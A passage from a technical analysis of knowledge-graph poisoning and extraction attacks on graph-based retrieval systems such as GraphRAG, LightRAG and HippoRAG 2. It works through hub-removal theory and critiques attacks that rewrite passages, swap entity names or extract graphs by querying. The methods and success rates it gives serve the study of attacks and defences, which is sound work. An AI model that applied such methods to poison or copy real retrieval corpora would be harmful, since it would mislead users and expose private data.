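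The derivation assumes that the edit changes only outgoing links. On an undirected graph, adding or deleting an edge changes the links of both endpoints, so both belong in $S$, and connecting a new, obscure node to a hub counts as an edit to the hub. The derivation also holds $v$ fixed. Since HippoRAG 2 takes its restart phrases from stored triples, a planted triple that matches the question can directly change $v$, and so where the walk starts, without the attacker needing a central node. The limit then grows by $\lVert v'-v\rVert_1$, which can be as large as 2, the maximum possible change.

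A small total change can also alter the answer. Suppose the question is how a might be connected to e, with half of the restarts at each, and the system keeps the five nodes with the highest weights. These are e, a, H, K and x, the person who connects the two cities. If an attacker deletes the edge between x and K, the weight of x falls from 0.044 to 0.017 and that of f rises from 0.027 to 0.042. The total change is only 0.065, but x drops from fifth place to joint last and f replaces it. The limit for this edit was 0.41 because K had a high weight.

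Deleting the edge between H and d instead has a similar limit, 0.37, but leaves the same five nodes at the top in the same order. The limit can be used to rule out edits that can't do much harm. Whether any of the remaining edits will do much harm depends on how close the competing nodes are and which of them the answer needs.

### Penalties for frequent entities

HippoRAG has a rule that reduces the influence of common entities, which its authors call node specificity. The system multiplies the restart weight of entity $i$ by

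$$s_i = \frac{1}{|P_i|},$$

where $P_i$ is the set of passages from which the system extracted the entity. Suppose a question names both H and e, and each residence in the example comes from its own passage. H then appears in five passages and e in one, so H's share of the restarts falls from a half to a sixth. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues removed this rule, the share of needed passages in the top five fell from 77.7% to 73.7% on HotpotQA and from 51.9% to 50.2% on MuSiQue, and it barely changed on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

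The rule affects only the entities where the walk restarts, so a hub that the walker reaches later keeps its full weight. If the question names a single entity, the rule multiplies every score by the same number and doesn't change the ranking. An attacker might also exploit the rule by planting extra passages that mention an entity to reduce its share of the restarts.

The HippoRAG 2 paper doesn't include this penalty in its description of how the system sets restart weights, though the software may still apply it. In the earlier example about Erik Hort's birthplace, Montebello has a restart weight of 1.0 and New York has 0.989. New York presumably appears in many more passages, so dividing by the number of passages would have made its weight much lower than Montebello's.

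Several systems penalise hubs. *Optimizing Hypergraph-Based RAG* (2026) divides an entity's score by the number of text chunks linked to it before starting the walk. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) divides the starting weights of entity types by the logarithm of their degree plus one. Going from 10 links to 1,000 cuts the weight by a factor of 100 under the first rule and by about 2.9 under the second. *LiteRAG* (2026) takes communities into account when penalising hubs, and reports that the penalty mainly shortens the text sent to the language model.

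*PAGE-RAG* (2026) calculates its penalty within a small graph built for each question. An entity that connects many of the candidate passages for that question gets a high penalty even if it is rare in the collection as a whole. This suits the walk better, since a globally rare entity can still dominate the walk for one question. But the answer may depend on such an entity, and the penalty could then hide it.

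### Truncation at large neighbourhoods

A hub can have more facts than the language model has room for. Gu, Mao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *GraphSteal* when they tried to copy a hidden knowledge graph by asking a system about one entity after another and recording the neighbours it revealed. They used hospital records and parts of Freebase to test LightRAG and a system in which a language model explores the graph step by step. In the hospital data, they recovered 92% of the nodes in graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, but only 64% in graphs with more than 5,000.

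Recovery also depended on the number of edges per node. It improved slightly as the average degree rose from 2 to 5, probably because the attacker had more than one route to each node, and fell once the average passed 8. At an average degree of 20, the attack found 67% of the nodes, and the largest correctly reconstructed piece of the graph covered 60%. Gu and colleagues blame the drop on hubs, where the system truncates lists of neighbours that exceed the model's length limit, and on errors that build up over successive questions, at least in the larger graphs. The experiments don't separate the two causes. Gu and colleagues list truncation at hubs as a limitation of their attack and suggest asking for a hub's neighbours in several batches.

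The same limit should make it harder to insert false facts at a hub. If a hub has 1,000 relations and the model has room for 50 chosen at random, a false relation has a 5% chance of being included. But when GraphRAG and LightRAG rank a hub's relations by the combined degree of the endpoints, the hub's own degree adds the same amount to every total, so the order depends only on the other node's degree. A false relation between the hub and a newly invented entity would be among the first to be cut, while one between the hub and another hub would probably be kept.

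## The argument that hubs are the weak points, premise by premise

The idea that an attacker should aim at hubs comes from research on networks such as the Internet. In some networks, a few nodes, the hubs, have an enormous number of edges. These networks can lose many nodes at random and stay connected, because most of the lost nodes have few edges, but removing the hubs splits them into disconnected pieces. Xiao and colleagues use this argument to explain why their attack on graph-based retrieval targets frequently mentioned entities. The argument applies to retrieval only if knowledge graphs have such hubs, poisoning a node works like removing it, answers depend on the whole graph staying connected, and attackers can find the hubs.

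### Removing nodes at random and by degree

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compares two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges. In one, edges joined random pairs of nodes, so most nodes had close to the average of four edges. In the other, each new node tended to attach to nodes that already had many edges, which produced hubs. In the network with hubs, removing 5% of the nodes at random left the average distance between nodes unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most edges doubled it. Removing about 18% of the nodes, starting with the best connected, broke the network into small fragments.

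The real networks were more fragile. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance between nodes, while removing the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. Removing the most-linked nodes broke up the Internet map at about 3% of nodes, and a sample of 325,729 web pages at 6.7%.

### The condition for staying connected

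Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000), explain these results with one ratio. If $k$ is a node's degree and angle brackets mean an average over all nodes, then

$$\kappa = \frac{\langle k^2 \rangle}{\langle k \rangle}.$$

A large, randomly wired network has a giant component, a connected piece that contains a sizeable share of all the nodes, if $\kappa$ is above 2. The reason is that $\kappa$ is the average degree of the node at the end of a randomly chosen edge. One of that node's edges is the one that led there, so it needs at least one more for the path to continue. If nodes fail at random, the giant component disappears once the failed share reaches

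$$p_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa - 1},$$

with $\kappa$ measured before the failures.

In an example graph of 1,000 entities, 800 have one edge, 190 have three, and 10 hubs have 40 each. The degrees add up to 1,770 and their squares to 18,510, so $\kappa$ is 10.5 and $p_c$ is 0.89. The graph would keep a giant component until about 89% of its nodes had failed at random.

If an attacker removes just the ten hubs, which have 400 of the 1,770 edge ends, each edge of a remaining node has a 22.6% chance of leading to a hub and disappearing. The original degrees of the remaining nodes give a $\kappa$ of 2,510/1,370, or 1.83. Allowing for the lost edges lowers it to $1.83 \times 0.774 + 0.226 = 1.64$. This is below 2, so removing 1% of the nodes destroys the giant component.

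The result depends on how sparse the rest of the graph is. If the 990 other entities had four edges each, removing the same ten hubs would leave $\kappa$ at 3.7 and the graph would hold together. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) derives an equation for this effect in scale-free networks, where the share of nodes with degree $k$ is proportional to $k^{-\gamma}$. For an exponent $\gamma$ of 2.5 and a smallest degree of 1, the equation predicts that the network breaks apart when about 5.6% of its nodes are removed, starting with the best-connected. If the smallest degree is 2, the threshold rises to about 20%.

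Sparse networks are also less robust to random failures than the argument suggests. In *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, by Link, LaViolette and colleagues, a network resembling the Internet, with many nodes of degree 1, lost half its nodes at random, and only about 25% of the remaining nodes were still in the giant component. In the 1,000-entity example, the giant component contains only about 53% of the nodes before any fail.

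Albert and colleagues report that their network without hubs broke up after about 28% of its nodes were removed, whether at random or by degree. But for random removal, the formula gives 75% in a large random network with an average degree of 4. The contrast between networks with and without hubs may therefore be smaller than their simulations suggest.

The condition also assumes random wiring, so it can't detect bridges. In the earlier example of two cities, H and K, joined only by person x, $\kappa$ is 2.75. Deleting x cuts the graph in two but only lowers $\kappa$ to 2.17, and deleting K raises it to 3. The example's nine nodes are too few for the condition to apply, but a large graph made of tight communities has the same problem, because its degrees don't show which edges connect the communities.

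### Do knowledge graphs have such hubs?

Xiao and colleagues state that knowledge graphs built from large text collections are often scale-free, with an exponent between 2 and 3, but they report no degree measurements. Network scientists disagree about how common scale-free networks are. Broido and Clauset (2018), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 927 data sets and found the strongest evidence of scale-free structure in 4% and the weakest in 52%. For the strongest level, nearly all the graphs derived from a data set had to fit a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 at least as well as alternatives such as the log-normal. Only 15 of the data sets were information networks, the category closest to knowledge graphs.

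Critics objected to the strict definition. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, count a network as scale-free if its degrees approach a power law for large $k$, regardless of their distribution at small $k$. They estimate that 49% of undirected networks qualify, while 24% of directed networks qualify on both in-degree and out-degree and 82% on at least one. *A Bayesian model for sparse graphs with flexible degree distribution* (2018) cites a similar reply by Barabási, that networks approach the scale-free property as they grow, so a finite network can deviate from it considerably. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares networks with smaller samples of themselves and concludes that many are scale-free.

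This dispute has little bearing on attacks. Broido and Clauset agree that their networks generally have heavy-tailed degrees, meaning that very large hubs are much more common than in a random network. Anyone with a particular graph can also calculate $\kappa$ and test the effect of removing the hubs without deciding whether the degrees follow a power law.

Large public knowledge graphs have enormous hubs. *Eigenvector localization in real networks and its implications for epidemic spreading* (Pastor-Satorras and Castellano, 2018) analyses a network of 3.9 million nodes from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Its largest hub has about 470,000 edges, while the average node has about 6. In Zhishi, a network of Chinese encyclopedia data, the largest hub is connected to about a third of the 373,000 nodes.

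The graphs that language models extract for retrieval experiments can be tiny by comparison. One published LightRAG graph has 436 nodes and 388 edges. Each edge can reduce the number of separate pieces by at most one, so this graph had at least 48 pieces before any attack. Its average degree is 1.8, and Broido and Clauset excluded graphs with averages below 2 as very unlikely to be scale-free. A published Microsoft GraphRAG graph has 347 nodes, 379 edges and an average degree of 2.2. If it is in one piece, it has only 33 more edges than the minimum needed to connect it.

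Graphs this sparse are easy to break up whether or not they have hubs, because there are few alternative paths and removing almost any node that isn't a leaf disconnects something. The published sizes also don't show whether these graphs have large hubs, since they give the average degree but not how the edges are distributed among nodes.

### Is poisoning like removal?

Network scientists remove a node together with all its edges, but attackers of retrieval systems usually change the graph in other ways. The table shows four changes to the graph of H and K. The correct answers are that a has lived in H, and that a is connected to e through H, x and K. The largest eigenvalue is the $\lambda$ in the definition of eigenvector centrality.

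| Change | Largest piece | Largest eigenvalue | Where has a lived? | How is a connected to e? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 of 9 nodes | 2.33 | H | through H, x and K |
| Delete H | 4 of 8 | 1.73 | no answer | no route |
| Swap the names H and K | 9 of 9 | 2.33 | K (false) | through K, x and H (false) |
| Add a false edge from a to K | 9 of 9 | 2.56 | H and K (K is false) | through K alone (false) |
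| Split H into two nodes | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | H | no route |

Deleting a node removes evidence, so the system may decline to answer, or the language model may answer correctly from its own training. Swapping names leaves every node and edge in place but makes the system return false statements that look well supported.

The attack by Xiao and colleagues lists the target entities of each type and replaces every mention of each one with the name of the entity before it in the list. No two entities end up with the same name, so with perfect extraction the new graph would have the same shape as the old one, with the same degrees and connected pieces. In practice, the replacement misses some pronouns and nicknames, so the real graph would also change shape somewhat. The false names are enough to explain wrong answers, although Xiao and colleagues describe the attack as damaging the graph's connectivity.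 When scored by whether the correct answer appears in the output, the attack succeeded more often against plain retrieval, which has no graph, than against Microsoft's GraphRAG.

Adding facts can't disconnect a graph. A new edge either joins two separate pieces or creates another route within one. An attacker who can only add passages therefore can't break up the graph as Albert and colleagues did, but can still mislead the system through a hub or push true facts about the hub out of the model's limited input.

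Splitting is the closest of the four to removal. Wen and colleagues' attack tries to split entities by rewording the pronouns and descriptions that refer to them. It scores each rewritten passage by how much the extracted entities and relations change, while keeping the overall meaning similar. Because the attack doesn't look for hubs, fragmenting the graph this way wouldn't show that hubs are the best places to attack.

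### How much of the graph an answer needs

Albert and colleagues measured distances between all pairs of nodes, but a typical multi-hop question needs only one chain of two to four edges. A system can answer it even if the rest of the graph is in pieces. The LightRAG graph, for example, has at least 48 separate pieces. Broad questions don't need long paths either, because GraphRAG answers them from community summaries, but losing a hub could change how it divides the graph into communities.

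Hubs can still matter for short chains because deleting them removes many facts, whether or not the giant component survives. The 1,000-entity example has 885 edges, each representing a fact. Deleting the ten hubs removes about 355 of them, or 40%, whereas deleting ten random nodes would remove about 2% on average. If each user asked about one randomly chosen fact, the hub attack would make about 40% of the questions unanswerable and leave the rest answerable, even though it destroys the giant component.

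The damage is greater for two-hop questions. A node of degree $k$ is the middle of $k(k-1)/2$ two-hop chains, so each hub in the example is the middle of 780 chains and each node with three edges is the middle of 3. The graph has 8,370 of these chains, and 93% have a hub in the middle. Removing the hubs leaves about 340 chains, or 4%. The ratio $\kappa$ from the connectivity condition is also relevant to two-hop questions, because the number of two-hop chains per edge is exactly $\kappa - 1$.

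These percentages would apply to real questions only if people asked about chains at random, and they don't. A chain might link two people through the country where both were born, but few users would ask about that connection. HotpotQA, with its hand-picked bridge entities, probably has few such questions, so removing a country would break many chains in the graph but few test questions. To know how much hubs matter, researchers need to calculate the percentages from the chains that real questions use.

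### Finding hubs and changing them

The largest hubs are easy to find, even for an attacker who can't see the graph. Because $\kappa$ is the average degree at the end of a random edge, someone who picks an entity from a random fact is likely to pick a well-connected one. In the 1,000-entity example, hubs make up 1% of the nodes but 23% of the edge ends. An attacker who reads a few dozen documents should find most of the hubs, and can often guess the biggest ones, such as countries, without reading anything. The methods described earlier, counting mentions or building a copy of the graph, should work better for the largest hubs than for lower-ranked entities, where small errors can change the order.

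Changing a hub can be much harder than finding one. In the network studies, removing a node counts as one step however many edges it has. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano note that removing DBpedia's largest hub removes 3.7% of all edges. An attacker who works through text has to alter every passage that supports those edges. Xiao and colleagues rewrite mentions throughout the collection, but the attacker in Wen and colleagues' study can edit only a small part of the text.

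If an attacker's budget is measured in deleted facts, targeting hubs has no advantage for one-hop questions. Deleting 355 facts about hubs removes no more answers than deleting 355 other facts, as long as users ask about all facts equally often. Targeting hubs still helps with two-hop questions, because an edge at a hub with 40 edges belongs to at least 39 chains, while an edge between two nodes with three edges each belongs to only 4. Adding a false fact about a hub uses no more of the budget than adding one about any other entity, but the system is more likely to truncate a hub's list of facts and so may leave out the false one.

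### The argument from eigenvalues

Xiao and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the argument. They take the largest eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table of $a_{uv}$ values, as a measure of how well information spreads through the graph. They then use the approximation

$$\lambda \approx \sqrt{k_{\max}},$$

where $k_{\max}$ is the highest degree. If it holds, the largest hub almost determines $\lambda$, and disturbing it should harm the whole graph.

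The approximation is exact for a star and close for the graph of H and K, where $\sqrt{5}$ is 2.24 and $\lambda$ is 2.33. Chung, Lu and Vu proved in *Spectra of random graphs with given expected degrees* (2003) that it holds for random scale-free graphs when the exponent $\gamma$ is above 2.5 and the highest degree is large enough. When $\gamma$ is between 2 and 2.5, $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $k_{\max}^{3-\gamma}$. With an exponent of 2.2, for example, it grows as the 0.8th power of the highest degree rather than as the square root. Xiao and colleagues assume an exponent between 2 and 3, so their approximation holds for only the upper half of that range.

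*Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties* (2017), by Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, found that 102 of 109 real networks did not meet the theorem's conditions. A simplified version, which estimates $\lambda$ as the larger of $\sqrt{k_{\max}}$ and $\kappa$, was wrong by 121% on average. Replacing $\kappa$ with the average degree inside the network's most densely connected core reduced the average error to 28%. They explain that $\lambda$ for the whole network is roughly the larger of two eigenvalues, that of the hub by itself and that of the core by itself.

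In DBpedia, the largest hub determines $\lambda$, which is 716, close to the 685 predicted by the square root of the hub's degree. Removing that hub lowers $\lambda$ by 21%. In Zhishi, $\lambda$ is 1,008, far above the square-root prediction of 357. In a co-authorship network of physicists, removing the largest hub left $\lambda$ unchanged at 18.04 because a dense group of 19 authors determined it.

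Pastor-Satorras and Castellano also simulated an epidemic on the DBpedia network, and removing the hub greatly reduced the number of infected nodes. The hub mattered because it and its neighbours kept reinfecting each other. Retrieval has no such process. In personalised PageRank, the walker moves according to a matrix whose rows each add up to 1, so the matrix's largest eigenvalue is always 1, whatever the attacker does to the edges. Chung and colleagues, by contrast, describe the adjacency matrix's eigenvalues as sensitive to the maximum degree, a local property, and use a different matrix to study how quickly a random walk spreads through a graph.

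The small graph shows that $\lambda$ can be a poor predictor of wrong answers. Deleting H lowers $\lambda$ by 26%, but the system can still find that e and f have both lived in K. Deleting K lowers $\lambda$ by only 4%, but the system can no longer find this. Swapping the names of the two cities doesn't change $\lambda$, but it makes the system give the wrong city for everyone who has lived in only one of them.

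Xiao and colleagues estimate the effect of an attack with the formula $\Delta\lambda \approx \mathbf{u}^{\top} \Delta A\, \mathbf{u}$, where $\Delta A$ is the change in the adjacency matrix and $\mathbf{u}$ is the list of eigenvector centralities, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The formula is meant for small changes. For the swap of H and K, it predicts a 29% fall in $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ doesn't change. They don't report $\lambda$ before and after their attack, so their experiments don't show whether larger changes in $\lambda$ are associated with more wrong answers.

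## Attacks that choose existing nodes by centrality or frequency

Two published papers describe attacks that target entities already in the text. Wen and colleagues use degree, betweenness and PageRank to decide which passages to rewrite. Xiao and colleagues swap the names of the most frequently mentioned entities. Both attacks often succeed in the papers' own tests, but neither paper compares central entities with ordinary ones under the same budget. Most of the results also have simpler explanations than damage to the graph's structure.

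### Scoring passages by centrality

The targeted attack in Wen and colleagues starts from a single question. A language model picks one entity from the question as the target. The attacker then gives each community containing that entity a vulnerability score,

$$V = \frac{(1+D_e)(1+C_e)}{\log(1+\text{TLen})},$$

where $D_e$ and $C_e$ are the target's degree and betweenness within the community and $\text{TLen}$ is the length of the community's summary. The reasoning is that a well-connected target influences more of the summary, and that a short summary takes fewer edits to change.

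The question determines the target before the score is applied, so the score can't favour hubs over other entities. It is used only to choose between communities containing the target. Microsoft's GraphRAG puts each node in one community per level, so this means choosing a level of the hierarchy.

Suppose the earlier graph of two cities, H and K, is one community with a 400-word summary, and H and its four leaves form a smaller community inside it with a 100-word summary. H has degree 5 and betweenness 22 in the large community, and degree 4 and betweenness 6 in the small one. With natural logarithms, the scores are 23.0 for the large community and 7.6 for the small one, so the attacker picks the large one. But network software often divides betweenness by the number of pairs of other nodes. H's betweenness is then 0.79 in the large community and 1 in the small one. The scores become 1.8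 and 2.2, so the attacker picks the small one. Wen and colleagues want to favour small communities, which fits the divided form of betweenness, but they don't specify which form they use.

Next, the attacker keeps only the target, its neighbours and the edges among them, collects the passages behind these nodes and edges, and ranks the passages by

$$C = w_1 S_{\text{graph}} + w_2 S_{\text{semantic}} + w_3 S_{\text{attitude}}.$$

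$S_{\text{graph}}$ is the PageRank of the passage's entity within this small neighbourhood, $S_{\text{semantic}}$ is the similarity between the passage and the question, and $S_{\text{attitude}}$ measures the passage's emotional tone. GPT-4o rewrites the top passages, subtly changing a fact or the tone, and the system builds its graph from the edited text.

PageRank within a neighbourhood is very different from PageRank in the whole graph. If the target is x, the person who has lived in both cities, the neighbourhood contains only x, H and K. In this neighbourhood x scores 0.49 and H scores 0.26, although H ranks far above x in the full graph. The target has an edge to every other node in its neighbourhood, so it nearly always ranks first. The structural term therefore mostly favours passages about the entity in the question, whether or not that entity is a hub.

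### Results on three texts

Wen and colleagues tested the attack on Microsoft's GraphRAG with *The Little Prince* and two Wikipedia articles. They compared it with PoisonedRAG, which adds passages, and with a crude attack that inserts emotionally charged keywords.

| Text | Targeted attack | PoisonedRAG | Inserted keywords | Words changed by the targeted attack (fewest / average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
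| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 71.5% | 18.2% | 48 / 155 |
| Financial crisis of 2007–2008 | 89.5% | 68.9% | 14.3% | 76 / 325 |
| Japanese asset price bubble | 91.2% | 70.8% | 15.8% | 113 / 334 |

The paper's summary reports the 93.1% success rate alongside the smallest edit, 48 words, but the average edit to *The Little Prince* was more than three times as long. The paper also gives the book's length as 94,496 words. English translations have about 17,000, so that figure is probably a character count. If so, the average edit changed about 0.9% of the words instead of the reported 0.16%.

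GPT-4o wrote 20 to 30 multi-hop questions for each text, people reviewed them, and a language model judged whether each attack had worked. With so few questions, a single one changes the success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points. The 93.1% matches 27 successes out of 29, but no whole number of successes out of 20 to 30 gives 89.5% or 91.2%. These figures may be averages over repeated runs, though the paper doesn't mention any.

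The 20-point lead over PoisonedRAG is weak evidence about the effect of centrality, because the two attacks differ in more than their choice of target. PoisonedRAG adds passages, so the true statement stays in the corpus and can still reach the summary, whereas rewriting a passage removes the true statement from it.

Wen and colleagues also varied the weights, which is a better test of the structural term. Ranking passages by structure alone gave a success rate of 65.3%, by relevance alone 58.2%, and by tone alone 51.7%. Equal weights gave 89.8%, and a weight of 0.5 for structure, with 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two, gave 91.2%. They conclude that structure should have priority. If the figures cover all three texts, though, tuning the weights gained about one question, and structure alone beat relevance alone by four to six questions.

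Combining the signals made a much larger difference than favouring any one of them. The paper doesn't report how well the attack does with passages chosen at random from the target's neighbourhood. The 51.7% for tone alone may be close to that baseline, since tone has no obvious connection to the graph. The paper also doesn't report whether questions about well-connected entities were easier to attack than questions about obscure ones, as they should be if the argument about hubs is right.

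The attack requires rewriting only a few passages. Rewriting the top passage gave a success rate of 55.8%, the top two 81.3% and the top three 91.2%, after which the rate levelled off. The edits target a single question, so an attacker would have to repeat the work for each unrelated question.

### How the attacker could get the scores

Wen and colleagues describe an attacker with no access to the constructed graph, but the attack needs that graph's communities, summaries and centrality scores. They don't explain where these come from. If they used the victim's own graph in their experiments, they tested a stronger attacker than the one they describe.

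An attacker would most likely build a copy of the graph from the same public text, and that copy might differ a good deal from the original. *ATOM* (2025), which describes a method for extracting dated facts from news, measured how much extraction varies between runs. GPT-4.1 extracted facts from the same opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles three times, with temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Agreement was measured by Jaccard similarity, the number of facts found in both runs divided by the number found in either. The second and third runs scored 0.21 and 0.22 against the first. When a model first broke the paragraphs into simple one-fact statements, the scores rose to 0.55 and 0.53.

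This test is strict because two facts match only if their entities, relation and dates all match. Two graphs can share few exact facts and still agree on which entities are hubs. But the number of entities can vary too. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (2026) builds a knowledge graph from drug-manufacturing documents, and repeated runs at a fixed temperature produced different numbers of entities and linked them to different passages.

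An attacker could also extract the victim's actual graph by querying the system. The extraction attack in *Query-Efficient Agentic Graph Extraction Attacks on GraphRAG Systems* (2026) recovered up to 90% of the entities and relationships from LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG. This approach requires access to a running system, and any edits to the source text take effect only after the victim rebuilds the graph.

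For this attack, a rough copy of the graph may be enough. If the structural term mostly selects passages about the target entity, an attacker could find nearly the same passages by searching the text for the entity's name. The choice of community would be less reliable, because small changes in the graph can move nodes from one community to another.

### Breaking the links between mentions

The untargeted attack in Wen and colleagues is the one that tries to split entities by rewording the phrases that refer to them. It ignores both centrality and the questions. A language model proposes small rewrites of each passage, and the attacker picks the one with the highest score

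$$I = \alpha S_{\text{entity}} + \beta S_{\text{relation}} + \gamma(1-S_{\text{vec}}),$$

where $S_{\text{entity}}$ and $S_{\text{relation}}$ measure how much the extracted entities and relations change, and $S_{\text{vec}}$ is the similarity in meaning between the old and new passages.

The formula doesn't match its description. Wen and colleagues intend the last term to keep the meaning close to the original, but $1-S_{\text{vec}}$ increases as the meaning drifts. The term also has the largest weight, 0.5, against 0.25 for each of the others. If they ran the formula as printed, the attack gave higher scores to rewrites that changed the meaning more, even though the model that wrote them had been asked to preserve it. Some wrong answers could then come from altered facts rather than split entities.

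The attack changed 60 words in the Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 in *The Little Prince*. Accuracy fell from 95% to 50% on Microsoft's GraphRAG and from 90% to 45% on LightRAG. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 5%, which suggests that the test had 20 questions. The first drop would then be from 19 correct answers to 10.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to a broken graph, and they compare the graphs before and after the attack:

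| System and text | Nodes before / after | Edges before / after | Edges that survived | Jaccard similarity of edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRAG, war article | 347 / 327 | 379 / 390 | 28% | 0.16 |
| GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104 / 97 | 119 / 121 | 35% | 0.21 |
| LightRAG, war article | 436 / 405 | 388 / 378 | 14% | 0.08 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163 / 131 | 175 / 167 | 23% | 0.14 |

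The paper doesn't report what happens when the same system rebuilds its graph from the unedited text, so we can't tell how much the attack contributed to the low similarities. In the first row, 274 of the 379 original edges disappeared, more than four for every edited word. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for many of them. *ATOM* reports similarities in much the same range, 0.21 and 0.22, with no edits, although its different model and matching rule prevent a direct comparison.

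The node counts don't fit the explanation well either. Splitting entities should create extra nodes, and Wen and colleagues write that nodes proliferate, but all four graphs ended up with fewer nodes. The average number of edges per node also rose in all four. Entities may still have split if the second run missed enough other entities, but these totals don't show that.

The fall in accuracy is harder to attribute to rebuilding. Wen and colleagues also tested an attack that replaces words with synonyms and ignores references between passages. Rebuilding after these less carefully chosen edits left accuracy at 85% on both systems, a drop of 5 to 10 points, compared with 45 points for the full attack.

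However, rebuilding can move scores by more than that. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a retrieval system built on PostgreSQL, tested a change to the ranking of results. The change seemed to lower accuracy by 5 points when each version of the system had its own index, but raised it by 10 points when all versions shared one. The test had only 20 questions, but repeated runs on a fixed graph agreed in all 80 comparisons, so the variation came from extraction. This 15-point swing is still much smaller than the 45-point losses on both GraphRAG and LightRAG, so the attack probably does cause wrong answers. But Wen and colleagues haven't shown that it does so by fragmenting the graph.

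### Exchanging the names of frequent entities

LogicPoison, the attack by Xiao and colleagues, uses a separate list of names for each type of entity. Each list contains the 5% of entities of that type that appear in the most documents, plus those that a language model picked out from the questions. The attack replaces each name with the one before it on the list, and the first name with the last. It doesn't change the questions or the correct answers.

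The frequency rule alone selects five percent of the 41,505 entities in the 2WikiMultiHopQA collection, or about 2,075, including roughly 840 people, 370 dates and 180 countries, cities and states. The attack adds no new passages, and Xiao and colleagues call the changes small, but they don't report how many words they replaced. The attacker also needs permission to rewrite the whole collection, which an insider is much more likely to have than someone who can edit a few Wikipedia pages.

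The tests used 500 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. They covered plain retrieval, Microsoft's GraphRAG, HippoRAG 2, and GFM-RAG, which uses a neural network trained on many graphs to find relevant documents. An attack counts as successful if the correct answer doesn't appear in the output. The table gives the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini, and the rate at which a language model judged the answer wrong.

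| Questions | System | Answer missing, PoisonedRAG | Answer missing, LogicPoison | Judged wrong, PoisonedRAG | Judged wrong, LogicPoison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Plain retrieval | 61.8 | 92.0 | 72.8 | 91.6 |
| HotpotQA | GraphRAG | 66.8 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 92.2 |
| HotpotQA | GFM-RAG | 71.6 | 81.0 | 70.4 | 78.0 |
| HotpotQA | HippoRAG 2 | 68.0 | 73.6 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Plain retrieval | 64.4 | 90.0 | 83.4 | 91.6 |
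| 2WikiMultiHopQA | GraphRAG | 58.6 | 78.4 | 77.4 | 95.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | GFM-RAG | 57.2 | 71.6 | 56.6 | 76.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | HippoRAG 2 | 74.8 | 82.8 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| MuSiQue | Plain retrieval | 64.0 | 99.2 | 77.8 | 99.2 |
| MuSiQue | GraphRAG | 59.6 | 91.4 | 77.6 | 97.0 |
| MuSiQue | GFM-RAG | 70.0 | 92.6 | 74.8 | 93.4 |
| MuSiQue | HippoRAG 2 | 67.2 | 90.2 | 68.0 | 88.0 |

LogicPoison beat PoisonedRAG in every comparison, including those with two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-32B. The margin was sometimes tiny, as with HippoRAG 2 on HotpotQA, where the judged rates of 66.2% and 66.0% differ by one question out of 500.

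It was also faster, taking about 1,400 seconds on average compared with 6,600 for PoisonedRAG. Choosing and swapping the frequent names took 125 of the 1,400 seconds and required no language model.

### Does the attack damage the graph?

A consistent swap of names leaves every connection in place, as swapping H and K showed, but Xiao and colleagues argue that LogicPoison works by breaking connections.

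In the paper's own example, the question is where the director of the film *Gaby: A True Story* was born. The correct chain runs from the film to its director, Luis Mandoki, and from him to Mexico City. According to the paper, the attack replaces Mandoki with Quentin Tarantino, so the system follows the chain to Tarantino's birthplace, Knoxville. But a consistent exchange would also replace Mandoki's name in the passage about his birth. That passage would then give Mexico City as Tarantino's birthplace, and the system would still answer correctly.

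The table shows what happens to a five-node graph (the film, the two directors and the two cities) when the attacker swaps different pairs of names.

| Names exchanged | Chain starting from the film | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Mandoki, then Mexico City | Mexico City |
| The two directors, everywhere | Tarantino, then Mexico City | Mexico City |
| The two cities, everywhere | Mandoki, then Knoxville | Knoxville (false) |
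| The two directors, only in the passage about the film | Tarantino, then Knoxville | Knoxville (false) |

The graph in every row has five nodes, three edges and two separate pieces, with one node of degree 2 and four of degree 1. The wrong answer in the paper's example matches the last row, where the replacement is inconsistent.

The same holds for longer chains. Let $\pi(e)$ be the new name for entity $e$, and let $f(s)$ be the correct answer to a question that starts from entity $s$. After a consistent exchange, the system finds

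$$\pi\big(f(\pi^{-1}(s))\big).$$

If the starting entity keeps its name, the system returns $\pi(f(s))$, the new name of the correct answer, so the result is wrong if the answer's name has changed. If the starting entity's name has changed, the system follows another entity's facts and will usually be wrong too. Changing only the names of the bridge entities between the start and the answer has no effect.

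In practice the exchange isn't perfectly consistent. The published procedure misses some pronouns and nicknames, and it changes names one at a time in the same copy of the text. Following it literally from the top of the list would change the first entity's name to the last entity's and later change it again, so two entities would end up with the same name. The released software may avoid this by replacing all names at once. In HippoRAG 2, the synonym edges also depend on the names themselves. When the facts about an entity move to a new name, the synonym edges stay with the old one, which changes the structure.

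These departures could break some chains, but Xiao and colleagues don't measure how many. To prove structural damage, they instead measure the share of questions for which the system retrieves every entity in the correct chain. For chains of more than two entities, that share fell from 80.3% to 4.9% for GFM-RAG and from 87.1% to 2.6% for HippoRAG 2. This measure is based on matching the original names, so it would count the second row of the table as a broken chain even though the path is intact and the answer is correct.

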